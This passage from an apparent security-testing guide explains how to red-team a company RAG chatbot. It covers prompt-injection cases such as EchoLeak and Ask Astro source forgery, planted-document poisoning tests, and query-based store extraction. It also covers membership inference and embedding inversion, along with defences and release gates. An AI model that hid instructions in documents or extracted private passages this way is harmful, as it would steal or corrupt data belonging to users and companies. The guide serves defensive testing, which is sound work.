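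Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production system, though its techniques were older. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot, also by malicious email, which researchers discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack hid inbox data in a link that the victim had to click, whereas EchoLeak needed no click. Willison, in a blog post on the Aim Labs report, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. With ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, the request carrying the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have seen nothing.

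If Microsoft had blocked only the automatic image, the attack would still have worked on anyone who clicked the link. Keeping outside email away from internal documents would have stopped the attack earlier, whatever the reply looked like. Testers should therefore switch off the later controls one at a time in staging to find out whether the earlier ones work alone.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it. A planted document could likewise suppress or change the staff chatbot's citations, so testers should rely on the retriever's log instead.

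### Ask Astro: text that outlives its source

An attacker can poison a document store without tricking the model. *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, covers an open-source support chatbot that reads official manuals, GitHub discussions and Stack Overflow answers. The firm found four flaws and rated only one highly severe. When someone deleted a page at its source, the chatbot kept its copy.

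An attacker who knew the schedule could post a false discussion just before the software collected new documents and delete it just afterwards. Forum moderators would find nothing, but the chatbot would keep using the text. The staff chatbot may have the same weakness if it copies the wiki every night. A tester can check by editing a page in the evening, restoring it in the morning and looking for the edited text in the store after the next copy.

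Another flaw let attackers forge sources. Ask Astro joined each GitHub discussion into one block of text, with the title, date and author in a fixed layout. Anyone could copy that layout in a comment to fake a separate discussion started by an employee of the company behind the software. Telling the model to trust only official authors would not have helped, because the attacker could also write the author's name. Trail of Bits rated this flaw low, and the developers fixed it.

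Prompt injection also received a low rating. In Ask Astro, a user could manipulate the model that rewords questions before the search, but this could only increase costs, not change the final answer. Trail of Bits attributes the missing deletion check mainly to Ask Astro's role as an example for other developers, who would have to add their own moderation. Developers who copied the example without adding moderation had the same problem.

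### Planting a marked document

OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending test documents through the real pipeline. A tester who pastes hostile text straight into a prompt learns how the model reacts, but not whether an attacker could get the text that far. For the staff chatbot, the test could go like this:

1. Choose an attacker and use only that person's access. An ordinary employee edits a wiki page, and a customer sends a support ticket.
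2. Write a harmless text with a marker that appears nowhere else. To imitate a false statement, the page gives 17 weeks as the notice period for parental leave, when the handbook gives twelve. To imitate a hidden instruction, the ticket asks the model to add an invented word to its answer.
3. Wait for the software to copy the text, then find it in the document store. Check that it is complete, where the software split it, and which source and access rules it carries.
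4. Ask a range of realistic questions, and record the rank of the planted passage and whether it reached the prompt.
5. Search the answers for the marker, and compare them with answers to the same questions before the test.

Adding any page can change an answer, so the team also needs a control page of the same length and on the same subject that contains only correct information. If the answers get worse with the control page too, the false statement isn't the only cause.

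The result has the same two parts as the attack:

success rate = share of questions for which the planted passage reaches the prompt × share of those for which the answer changes

Here are invented results for 40 questions about leave and 40 about an IT problem:

| | False notice period in the wiki | Instruction in a support ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Passage found in the store | Yes | Yes |
| Reached the prompt | 24 of 40 (60%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
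| Changed the answer | 18 of those 24 (75%) | 3 of those 4 (75%) |
| Success rate | 45% | 7.5% |

The ticket looks much less dangerous than the wiki page only because the retriever seldom chose it. Once it reached the model, it worked as often as the wiki page did, so a better-written ticket or a new retriever could raise the 7.5% considerably. But four cases are too few to rely on. The testers should insert the ticket by hand into 40 prompts, among the passages that the retriever chose, and measure how often it works once it reaches the model. This shortcut is valid once they have shown that a ticket can get through the pipeline.

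Similarly, if a planted text never reaches the prompt at all, the attack on the model remains untested.

Many testers write a false page that is certain to rank first in the search results. OWASP AI Exchange recommends also testing less relevant pages, since a reranker or keyword search can bring up unexpected passages. For the staff chatbot, the team could write three versions of the false page: one that repeats a likely question, one that discusses leave in general, and one that mentions the notice period at the end of a page about office moves. It can then place the same passage first in one run and second in another to see whether the order affects the answer.

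**Source labels.** The testers label identical text in different ways, for example as a customer's ticket, a wiki page and a handbook page, and change the author and date. If the model treats the text as true more often when it is labelled as a handbook page, they have to find out who can set that label. They should try to forge it from an ordinary account, both by editing the file's properties and by imitating the layout of a handbook entry inside a wiki page, as in Ask Astro.

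The text that software extracts from a document for the model can differ from what the person approving the document sees on the page. To check for this, the testers put a different marker in the body, in white text, in a comment, in an image description and in the file's properties, then save the document as a PDF, a word-processing file and a web page. If a marker reaches the document store from a place the reader can't see, hidden instructions could get in the same way, even if the model ignores the marker.

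### Controlling what enters the store

The most direct defence is to keep bad text out. Only the personnel department can edit the handbook, which already gives it some protection. The company could require a second person to approve wiki changes on sensitive subjects such as pay and leave. It could also exclude support tickets from the store, or admit only summaries written by support staff. Approval slows down honest edits and fails when the approver makes a mistake, but it works equally well against false statements, hidden instructions and texts meant to cause refusals.

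Researchers have paid little attention to defending the document store. Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 studies of RAG security published up to April 2026. Of the 64 mainly about attacks, 42 describe attacks that start at the document store, but only four of the 56 mainly about defences start there. Two of those four record where documents come from, and the other two trace a bad answer back to the passage that caused it, after the harm has occurred.

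The counts cover only research papers, so they leave out controls such as editing rights and review by a second person, which are too old to justify a paper on RAG. Still, the imbalance means that a company has few tested products to buy for this stage. The survey also found that 31 of the attack studies targeted unknown future questions or tried to collect unknown documents. Only two of the defence studies addressed such attacks, and both were mainly about leaks. A defence that performs well in a paper has therefore usually been tested against an attacker with a fixed list of questions.

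Trail of Bits recommends that software promptly remove a text from the store when it disappears from its source, and that people at the company also review the store. If the company relied on a forum's moderators, it would depend on people with other priorities to keep the store accurate. For the staff chatbot, a reviewer could start with the recently changed passages that the retriever selects most often.

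### Filters and warnings

Filters look for abnormal text, often by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text. This easily catches strings of computed characters. Zou and colleagues found that it could not filter out their planted passages without also rejecting many clean ones, because GPT-4 had written the planted text and it read normally. Removing duplicates had no effect on their attack, since each passage was worded differently.

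A language model can also act as the filter. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, such a detector caught 95% of planted instructions, and only 6% of those attacks still succeeded. But it caught just 10% of planted false statements and wrongly flagged 20% of clean texts. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to look for their natural-looking documents, and it found 2.6% of them. A false notice period contains nothing suspicious in itself, so a filter could recognise it only by comparing it with the correct one.

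Comparing documents is more promising for a company than for a search engine, because the company can decide which source is right. Software could flag any wiki passage whose numbers conflict with the handbook and send it to the personnel department. This would not help with subjects the handbook doesn't cover.

Rewording the employee's question before the search is meant to disrupt attacks that rely on its exact wording. This cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. It hardly helped against Chen and colleagues' documents, which are designed to work with many wordings.

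### Separating instructions from data

Developers can mark retrieved text as reference material and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping text from outside the company in special labels. When Zhang and colleagues added a warning to the prompt, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 78% to 63%. The success rate of planted false statements stayed at 92% to 94%, because a model can follow the warning and still use a false statement as reference material.

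Ask Astro illustrates another weakness of labels. If an attacker can write the label that marks the end of outside text, whatever follows may appear to come from the company. The application has to remove or alter any copy of its own labels in a document, and testers should plant a copy to check that it does.

Keeping the material separate is more dependable. The staff chatbot could refuse to combine support tickets with passages from restricted folders in one prompt, and could disable the help desk tool whenever the prompt contains a customer's text. A hidden instruction may still succeed, but the chatbot would have no restricted passages to reveal and no help desk tool to use. Employees would lose some convenience, since they would have to open a ticket themselves after asking about a customer's problem. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft responded to EchoLeak similarly, with options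 to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers.

The risk also depends on how well the model itself resists hidden instructions, and newer models have more training against them. The models in these poisoning experiments date from 2023 to 2025, so the reported percentages are out of date. Stronger models are still not enough on their own, since every model in the competition that CAISI helped to analyse failed at least once. That result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. A company can measure its own attack success rate by running its planted instructions against each model it is considering, with the same passages in the prompt. BIPIA, a public test set that Xu and colleagues describe, offers 250 attacker goals across five tasks as a starting point.

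### Combining answers from isolated passages

One family of defences limits the harm a bad passage can do if it reaches the model. The application has the model answer the question once for each retrieved passage, using only that passage, then combines the answers, for example by taking the most common one. A hidden instruction can corrupt the answer from its own passage but not the answers from the others.

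RobustRAG, the best-known method of this kind, mathematically guarantees that its final answers to some questions will be correct whatever the attacker writes, as long as the attacker controls no more than a set number of the retrieved passages. The share of questions with this guarantee is its certified accuracy. Xu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 69% to 71% on RQA-MC, a set of multiple-choice questions, and 31% to 38% on RQA, which requires written answers. These are minimums, so accuracy against any particular attack may be higher. RobustRAG is also one of the few defences whose developers tested them against attackers who knew how they worked.

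The guarantee holds only if good evidence outweighs bad. In the example at the start of this section, three planted passages would outvote two clean ones, and the false answer would win. Even a single planted passage can be a problem when few of the clean ones contain the answer. If two passages support the right answer, two lack it and one supports a false answer, the right answer wins two votes to one, and the attacker needs only one more passage for a tie.

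The staff chatbot would have to change before it could use this method, because with two passages in the prompt, one planted text is enough to produce a tie. Answering from each passage separately suits questions that one passage can settle, but the parental leave entitlement and the exception for new employees are in different passages. A model that reads them one at a time may never connect them, and the vote could then produce a confident but wrong answer for a new employee, even without an attacker. The company could keep separate answers for short factual questions, such as the length of a notice period, and rerun its ordinary test questions to see how many the chatbot no longer answers correctly after the change.

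## Testing for leaks from the document store

A leak lets private information out of the staff chatbot's document store. An ordinary employee might receive a passage from the salary folder, copy customers' details a few at a time, or learn that a file on redundancies exists. Someone who steals a copy of the store might turn its embeddings back into text. These leaks arise in different parts of the pipeline, so they need separate tests.

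### Passages the employee may not open

OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing permissions without the language model. Testers send searches directly to the document store while signed in as different users, then compare the results with the access rules of the original folders. If an ordinary employee's search returns a salary passage, the application fails the test, even if the model would have declined to repeat it, because the passage may already have been logged, sent to an outside company that runs the reranker, or placed in a prompt where a hidden instruction like the one in EchoLeak could send it elsewhere.

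The application can apply the access rules before or after it selects the top k passages. Suppose k is 10 and the employee isn't allowed to open 8 of the 10 nearest passages. Filtering afterwards leaves 2, even if the store holds dozens of permitted passages on the subject. Filtering first gives the employee 10 permitted passages and keeps the 8 forbidden ones out of every later step. Some developers fetch 100 passages and then filter, which makes a shortage less likely but moves more forbidden text through the software.

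Many vector databases save time by searching only part of the index. If a filter applied before the search excludes most of the store, they can miss permitted passages, so testers should measure recall separately for each role.

For the permission test itself, the team could write 50 invented documents, each with a unique code, and open each one to a single role:

| Role | Documents it may open | Documents it may not open |
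|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employees | 13 | 37 |
| Personnel staff | 13 | 37 |
| Senior managers | 12 | 38 |
| Support staff | 12 | 38 |
| Total | 50 | 150 |

For each document, the testers write a search that closely matches its text and run it from all four accounts. Of the 200 searches, 50 should return the document and 150 should not. The 50 permitted searches are necessary because a broken index that returned nothing would pass the other 150. The testers also set k, the number of results returned, high because a limit of ten would miss a forbidden document ranked eleventh.

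Permission errors tend to come in groups, because one software fault affects every document with the same kind of rule. The 50 documents should therefore include files that inherit a folder's rules, files shared with one named person, and files moved from an open folder to a restricted one. Suppose 3 of the 150 forbidden searches return the document, and all 3 involve moved files. The overall failure rate of 2% would be misleading if the software mishandles every moved file.

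The testers then repeat some searches through the chatbot. Applications often search the store using their own account, which can read everything, and rely on a filter to limit the results to what the employee may see. A tester should try changing the role in the browser's request, and check whether typing "I am a senior manager" changes the retrieved passages. The filter should take the employee's identity only from the sign-in.

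Restricting retrieval by role is an old recommendation, and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating Security Risks in Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) LLM Applications*, gave the example of marketing staff who should not retrieve everything that researchers can. Some stores link documents in a graph, which creates a more recent problem because a permitted document can lead to a forbidden one. Xu and colleagues describe a defence called Retrieval Pivot that checks the user's rights at every link. The staff chatbot needs a similar check if its software fetches the passages on either side of a match to give the model more context.

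### Old copies in indexes and caches

An application can pass all 200 searches on Monday and fail on Tuesday because someone has changed a folder's access rules. OWASP AI Exchange's check for deleted documents therefore also covers newly restricted ones. For the chatbot, testers could delete one test document, restrict another, and search for both every few minutes from an account that should no longer find them.

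If the software copies access rules once a night, a restriction can take up to 24 hours to reach the chatbot. If a manager moves the redundancy plan out of an open folder at nine in the morning, employees can no longer open the file, but they can question the chatbot about it until the rules are copied that night. The company can copy the rules more often, or have the application check the original folder before it uses a passage, though this check slows each answer. Testers should also move an employee out of the personnel department and time how long that account keeps its old access.

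To save money, an application may cache its answers and reuse one when a new question is similar enough, which bypasses the retriever. If a senior manager asks about salary bands and an ordinary employee then asks the same thing, the employee may receive the answer generated for the manager. The permission matrix would not reveal this leak, because no search takes place. Testers have to ask from the manager's account first and the employee's second, then repeat the test with different wording. The application should either reuse an answer only for people with the same access rights or never store answers based on restricted documents.

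The risk is greater when a supplier runs one chatbot service for many companies, since a shared cache could give one customer's answer to another. To test this, the team creates accounts for two invented customers. It plants a marked document for the first, asks about it from that customer's account, then asks the same question from the second's. The testers should also compare response times, because an unusually fast reply to a question the second customer has never asked before may reveal that someone else asked it, even if the reply contains nothing confidential.

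### Copying the store through questions

Access rules help less when an application may use a document but not disclose all of it. Every employee can currently read the support tickets. Suppose the company tightens this rule so that the chatbot may still use tickets to explain a known fault to anyone but may not reveal customers' names. The chatbot could then reveal a name by accident. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that includes details from a patient's file when it answers a general question about radiation therapy.

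A deliberate attacker asks many questions and collects the answers. Usually, one part of each question steers the retriever towards new passages and another tells the model to repeat them. Early attacks used fixed lists of questions and often got the same passages again. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) introduced an attack that adapts its questions as it goes to try to cover the whole store.

*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that creates new questions by taking a passage already extracted and replacing words until its embedding is far from those of earlier questions. The attacker needs no second language model and no knowledge of the target's embedding model. The paper tests the attack on five applications that use small open models and hold 1,000 documents each. It recovered 69% to 79% of the documents from three applications in 2,000 questions, and 92% and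 97% from the other two in 1,000. Recovering half the documents took between 208 and 997 questions. A document counted as recovered if the stolen text overlapped substantially with the original, so some copies were incomplete.

Stronger models do not reliably leak less. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, ran six attacks with 200 questions each and measured the leaked passages as a share of the most that 200 questions could have retrieved. These are the results of two of the attacks on a store of company emails:

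| Model in the application | *Pirates of the RAG* attack | RAG-Thief attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.2% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 64.4% |

Testing with only one of the two attacks would have missed a leak, because GPT-5.1 appeared safe under RAG-Thief and DeepSeek-V3 appeared safe under the other attack. In the study, models that followed instructions better tended to leak more (correlation 0.58). Upgrading to a more capable model could therefore make this leak worse, so a company should repeat the test after each change of model.

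The *LeakDojo* results also show how to find out which step stopped an attack:

leakage ≈ share of retrieved passages that are new × share of questions that make the model repeat text

For the first attack on DeepSeek-V3, this gives 75.4% × 12.0% ≈ 9%, close to the measured 6.8%. The retriever supplied plenty of new passages, and the leak stayed small only because the model failed to follow the command, so a differently worded command might have worked.

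### Ordinary-looking questions

Demands to repeat text are easy to recognise. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model screen the questions, leakage from the original six attacks on one application fell to 2% or less. When they disguised the demand as part of a harmless task, attacks that passed the same screening leaked up to 60%. A second filter, which blocked replies too similar to the retrieved passages, reduced the maximum to 30%.

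Some attackers give no such command. In *Connect the Dots*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a program that maps the facts in earlier answers and looks for gaps. If those answers gave the remedy for two software faults but not for a third, the program sends a question about the third. With 1,000 questions, it reached an average of 66.8% of the documents in stores of 1,000, compared with 46.1% for IKEA, an earlier attack that also uses natural questions. A model that screened the questions for bad intent flagged only 1.07% of them.

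These percentages count every document the retriever found, even if the answer revealed little of it. To test how useful the answers were, Yao and colleagues used the stolen material to build copies of three of the applications. The copies answered only 38% to 53% of the test questions and declined the rest. The attack still collected a good deal of information, but much less than two-thirds of the text.

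*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), also known as KE-Bench, compares six attacks using a third way of counting. It divides the number of different passages retrieved by the total number retrieved, including repeats. The best attack averaged 60.9% and IKEA averaged 24.5%. These are shares of the passages retrieved, not of the whole store. If 200 questions retrieve two passages each and 60.9% of the results are new, the attacker has reached 244 passages, or 0.24% of a store of 100,000.

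The size of the store and the number of passages per question set an upper limit:

largest share retrieved = questions × passages per question / passages in the store

In Yao and colleagues' tests, 1,000 questions that each retrieved 10 documents could have covered the store ten times over. A limit on questions protects the whole store much better than it protects a small, sensitive part of it. Suppose the staff chatbot's store has 50,000 passages, each prompt includes two of them, and an employee may ask 200 questions a day. One account can then reach at most 400 passages a day, or 0.8% of the store. But if only 300 passages in the store concern a particular customer, an employee could in principle collect them all in a day.

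Testers could measure the leak by adding 500 invented tickets to staging, each with a different customer name, and questioning the chatbot from an ordinary account for three days. Suppose 600 questions retrieve 310 of the tickets and the replies reveal 45 of the names. The chatbot has then disclosed 9% of the names, but the retriever has given it 62% of the tickets, which an attacker could extract with better-worded questions. The report should give both figures and show how they grew with the number of questions. If new names were still appearing on the third day, more questions would probably reveal more.

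### Limiting extraction

One defence is to reject passages whose similarity to the question is below a minimum score. This works best against questions made of unnatural text, which tend to have low scores. Qi and colleagues found that a minimum of 0.3 noticeably weakened these attacks but had less effect on attacks that used natural questions. At 0.5 or higher, nearly all the attacks failed, but the retriever also missed many passages that legitimate users needed. The right minimum depends on the embedding model, so the company has to find it by testing its own ordinary questions.

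Having a model summarise the retrieved passages can also reduce leakage. In Qi and colleagues' test on Vietnamese medical questions and answers, an instruction to summarise reduced one attack's word-for-word overlap from 100% to about 4%. In the *LeakDojo* tests, a separate summarising step also cut leakage, but it made the answers less faithful to the documents. A summary can still contain a customer's name, so testers should search for names planted in the documents as well as for copied sentences.

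The application can also put fewer passages in each prompt. When Yao and colleagues raised the number from 5 to 20, their attack reached more than 60% of one store in 1,000 questions, up from about 28%. With fewer passages, however, an answer may lack one it needs.

Since each question can look harmless on its own, monitoring has to cover the whole series. The company could monitor the chatbot's log and raise an alert when one employee's questions retrieve tickets from an unusual number of customers. Yao and colleagues consider this kind of analysis promising but did not test it. The company can run the alert on the testers' three days of questions and on a normal week's traffic to see whether it distinguishes the two.

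### Learning that a document exists

The presence of a document in the store can itself be confidential. An employee can safely learn that the store contains the handbook, but not that it contains a disciplinary report on a named colleague or a contract with a company that the employer plans to buy.

In a membership inference attack, someone who has a document, or can guess its contents, tries to find out whether the application has it too. Xu and colleagues describe several methods. An attacker can compare the application's replies with the document, hide some of its words and see whether the application fills them in, or ask questions that only someone with the document could answer. Naseh and colleagues reported in 2025 that the last method worked with 30 natural-looking questions per document, at a cost of less than two cents.

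An application's error messages can also reveal that a restricted document exists. If the chatbot replies "You do not have access to these documents" to a question about redundancies, but "The documents do not cover this" to one about sabbaticals, the employee learns that there is a redundancy file. Both questions should get the same reply.

For a fuller test, the team invents 40 documents and loads a random 20 into the store. It asks ten questions about each of the 40 and scores each document by the number of correct answers. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a document in the store scores higher than one outside it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

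For example, suppose four documents in the store score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and four documents outside it score 5, 3, 2 and 1. There are 16 ways to pair a document from the first group with one from the second. The stored document scores higher in 14 pairs, ties in one and scores lower in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 14.5/16 = 0.91. The testers should also report how many stored documents an attacker could identify without a false alarm. Here an attacker could identify three of the four, because they score higher than every document outside the store.

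An application that answers well from its documents will have a high AUC for any document the user is allowed to read. The test therefore has to use an account without access to the 20 stored documents, for which the AUC should be near 0.5. With 20 documents in each group, chance alone can produce an AUC anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.68, so a more precise result requires more documents.

If the access filter runs before the search, a restricted document cannot affect the answer. Leaks are harder to prevent when the chatbot is allowed to use a document but not disclose it, because using the document changes its replies. If a document's existence is secret, the safest choice is to keep it out of any store that serves people who must not know about it.

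### Recovering text from stolen embeddings

A thief who has a backup of the document store, or the password to its database, can steal text without using the chatbot. OWASP AI Exchange recommends simulating this by giving testers direct read access and asking them to reconstruct the original text from the embeddings. Testers should first check whether the store also contains the text in readable form. The staff chatbot stores each passage next to its embedding, so a thief could read the passage directly. Reconstruction matters when the company encrypts the text, keeps it elsewhere, or deletes a passage but leaves its embedding behind.

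In this attack, a model guesses the text, converts the guess into an embedding, compares it with the stolen one and revises the guess. In 2023, Morris and colleagues used this method to recover 92% of 32-token texts (about two dozen words each) exactly. They could run the same embedding model as the victim. Exact recovery was much rarer for 128-token texts, but an attacker may need only a name or a salary. They also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

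Jha and colleagues showed in 2025 that attackers no longer need to know the embedding model. An attacker who has only the stolen embeddings can translate them into the embedding space of a familiar model, which reveals the subjects of documents and some sensitive details, but usually not the exact text. A company therefore gains little security by keeping the name of its embedding model secret.

The staff chatbot's passages are often longer than 32 tokens, so its testers should use invented passages about as long as the real ones. They can count the names and amounts they recover as well as the complete texts. As a control, they repeat the attack with the embeddings shuffled among the passages, because a model may reproduce common phrases without using any information from the embedding.

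Encryption protects a stolen backup unless the thief also has the key, but it does not stop someone with a valid password, because the database decrypts its contents for anyone who signs in. Huang noted in 2023 that many vector databases had no built-in encryption, so the company should check whether its own product does. Some methods can search embeddings without decrypting them, but Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that these methods are difficult to use at scale. For most companies, tight limits on who can read the database and its backups will be more practical.

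### Differential privacy and redaction

Differential privacy limits how much any one document can affect what an application reveals. Developers add calibrated randomness so that, for any two stores D and D′ that differ by one document, and any set of possible outputs S,

P(output from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding the document can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. At ε = 1, it can multiply the probability by up to 2.7. The guarantee weakens with each answer because, in the simplest calculation, the values of ε add up. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 give a total of 10, which allows the probability to rise by a factor of up to about 22,000.

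Differential privacy suits questions that many documents help to answer, such as which faults customers report most often. It is a poor fit for the parental leave question, because one handbook page should determine the answer and differential privacy is designed to prevent any single document from having that much influence. Koga and colleagues reported in 2024 that their differentially private form of RAG gave better answers than a model without retrieval at an ε of about 10, a level at which the formal privacy guarantee is weak.

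Developers can also apply differential privacy once, to create artificial documents that the application searches instead of the real ones. Xu and colleagues describe such a system, DP-SynRAG, whose privacy guarantee does not weaken with each new question. An artificial support archive may preserve common faults but lose the details of unusual ones.

Redaction removes names, addresses and other details before the software indexes a document. It provides no mathematical guarantee of privacy, but it leaves the rest of the text intact. Redaction software also misses some details. If testers plant 500 customer names in the documents and find 15 still in the store, the software has missed 3%. The testers should also read some of the redacted tickets, because a description of an unusual order may identify the customer without a name.

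Published studies are a poor guide to which defence costs least. According to Xu and colleagues, researchers report leaks in units that cannot be compared, and confidentiality defences commonly make answers worse or slower. The company can measure the cost by asking the same questions before and after it adds a defence. Here are invented results for redacting the support tickets:

| Questions | Correct before | Correct after |
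|---|---|---|
| 160 ordinary questions from all employees | 125 | 123 |
| 40 questions from support staff about particular customers | 34 | 9 |

Redaction hardly affects most employees, but it makes the chatbot almost useless to support staff who need to find a customer's earlier complaints. The company could keep two copies of the tickets, a redacted one for everyone and a complete one that only support staff can search. The permission tests would then need to cover the complete copy separately.

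## Fitting the tests into software delivery

By the time a consultancy delivers its report on the staff chatbot, developers may have rewritten the standing instructions, and employees will have edited hundreds of wiki pages. The findings may no longer apply to the version in use. The company therefore has to repeat the tests as the chatbot changes, decide which failures stop a release, and assign someone to fix each one.

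### When each test runs

Many teams leave red teaming until last. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then a serious finding can delay the launch, so managers have a reason to resist it. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the attackers should let the defending team win. In another project, testers broke into the back end of a weather-prediction system, and managers ordered them to stop.

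In its main guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan) recommends that the red team start analysing risks while the company is still planning the system. A tester at the chatbot's design review could have asked why the help desk tool accepts an employee's name from the model. Changing the design then would have taken an hour of discussion.

The company could spread its tests over five moments, with time limits that suit its own pace:

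| Moment | What runs | Time limit | Who acts on a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | No software; developers and a tester go through the planned sources, tools and access rules | Two hours | The product manager |
| Each code change | 200 permission searches, direct calls to the help desk tool, 50 stored cases once each | 10 minutes | The developer who made the change |
| Every night | The 50 cases five times each, 200 ordinary questions, planted documents, deletion and cache tests | Until 7 a.m. | A developer on a weekly rota |
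| Release | All of these on the exact version due for release, plus held-out cases and new attacks by people | One day for a small change, a week for a new model or tool | The release manager; the security department has a veto |
| Operation | Hourly permission searches, alerts, a weekly sample of real conversations | Minutes for an alert | Security staff and the documents' owners |

The permission searches and direct tool calls need no language model, so they finish quickly and nearly always give the same result each time. Attack conversations are slower and their results vary, so most of them can run overnight. If developers had to wait an hour after every change, they would start testing several changes together and couldn't tell which one had caused a failure.

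Few teams seem to be this organised. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 19 people who build or evaluate products based on language models. Twelve began with informal "vibe checks", and 11 had tried to turn their methods into reusable tests, mostly without getting as far as they wanted. It also cites a study of Microsoft teams by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. In that study, manual testing took up 76.6% of the teams' effort, and only 36.3% had proper ways to evaluate their products.

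Many of the 19 interviewees had plenty of test results but couldn't act on them because they didn't know whether the prompt, the retriever or the model had caused a failure. One interviewee avoided this by linking every test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product no longer met. The chatbot's testers save the retrieved passages and tool calls with each result, which also helps them trace failures.

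### Changes that call for a retest

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is NIST's guidance for companies that develop AI models or build them into other software. It recommends retesting a model after retraining it or adding a data source, and suggests including automated tests in the development pipeline. The Japanese guide adds changes to standing instructions and security measures as reasons to retest. Neither list includes changes to the embedding model or to how documents are split into passages, which can alter a RAG application's answers just as much.

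| Change | What may go wrong | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The new model follows hidden instructions more readily, or phrases refusals in a way the judge misreads | Every test that uses the model, and the check of the judge |
| Standing instructions | The chatbot declines too much or too little | Ordinary and unanswerable questions, direct prompt injection |
| Embedding model | Similarity scores shift, so an old minimum score no longer fits | Retrieval for each role, planted documents, extraction attacks |
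| Passage splitting | A rule loses its exception, or a passage loses its access rule | Retrieval, complete answers, permission searches |
| Retriever or reranker | Different passages reach the prompt | Retrieval, planted documents, permission searches |
| Data source | New people can write to the store, or new secrets enter it | Planted documents from that source, permission searches |
| Permissions | An index or cache keeps the old rules | Permission searches, cache tests |
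| Tools | The model can do something new | Direct calls, hidden instructions, cost limits |

Changing the embedding model also means converting every passage again, because embeddings from two models are not comparable.

NIST's guidance covers only cybersecurity and leaves out the deployment and operation of AI systems. It supplements a general framework for secure software, which NIST is revising. NIST published a draft of the revision, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. A contract that cites the framework should therefore name the version.

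### When the documents change but the code doesn't

Tests that run only when developers change the staff chatbot would miss other changes that can affect its answers. A new wiki page on parental leave can push the handbook's exception for new employees out of the prompt. Someone may open a restricted folder to everyone, or the provider may update the model. Employees may also start asking about a merger that no test question covers.

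The nightly copying of documents is a good point at which to start tests. Instead of adding new text straight to the live store, the software can build a second copy of the index and then do the following:

1. List the passages that people have added, changed or removed.
2. Check that every passage has an access rule, and run the permission searches on the new copy.
3. Run the retriever and reranker on the 200 test questions with both copies, without asking the model for answers.
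4. Generate and score a new answer wherever the selected passages differ.
5. Switch to the new copy if the tests pass. Otherwise, keep the old one and alert the owner of the documents that caused the failure.

Suppose 300 passages change overnight, and this alters which passages are selected for 14 of the 200 test questions. The model needs to answer only those 14, so the company can afford to run the test every night. The software should also report any new folder whose passages aren't selected for any test question, because answers based on that folder remain untested.

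The software should apply deletions and new restrictions to the live store immediately, without waiting for step 5. Otherwise, if the tests failed and the chatbot kept the old copy, employees could go on reading a page that someone restricted the day before.

### Designing the release gate

A release gate is a rule that blocks a version when its tests fail. The rule can be simple for outcomes that need a fix after a single confirmed success. One forbidden passage in the permission searches, one ticket in another employee's name or one leaked salary figure stops the release. If a permission search fails and then passes on a second run, developers should look for a cause, such as a delay in updating access rules, rather than accept the second result.

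For milder failures, a version passes when the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is below the maximum in the test plan, and fails when the lower bound is above it. If the maximum falls between the two bounds, the team runs more cases, up to a limit set in advance, because otherwise it could keep testing until a bad version happened to pass.

For ordinary questions, the gate can compare the new version with the last release. But if it blocks only statistically significant drops, quality can decline slowly over many releases. If each of ten releases loses one percentage point, a 200-question test will probably miss each loss, but the tenth version will be ten points worse than the original. The gate should also compare each version with a fixed reference version.

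Sooner or later, someone will want to release a version that failed its tests. The company should decide beforehand who may approve such a release, and require a written reason. The pressure that Ren and colleagues describe is a good reason not to leave the decision to the person responsible for the release date.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a working gate for an in-house marketing assistant that had not yet gone live. Every merge of new code into the main version started tests of task success, continuity across a conversation, response time, safety and whether answers cited evidence. A build that met all five targets could go forward, and one that narrowly missed a target waited for engineers to review it. The gate rejected any build with a serious shortfall, such as a score below 70% of its target.

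In four weeks and 38 runs, the gate passed 36 builds and rejected two. The rejected builds came from the first two runs, when only 50% of the answers that needed evidence cited any, against a target of 80%. The study shows that a team can run such a gate routinely, but two failures at the start are little evidence of how well it catches later ones. Maiorano reports that both bad builds would have passed without the evidence measure, but they were classed as bad because of that measure, so the comparison is circular.

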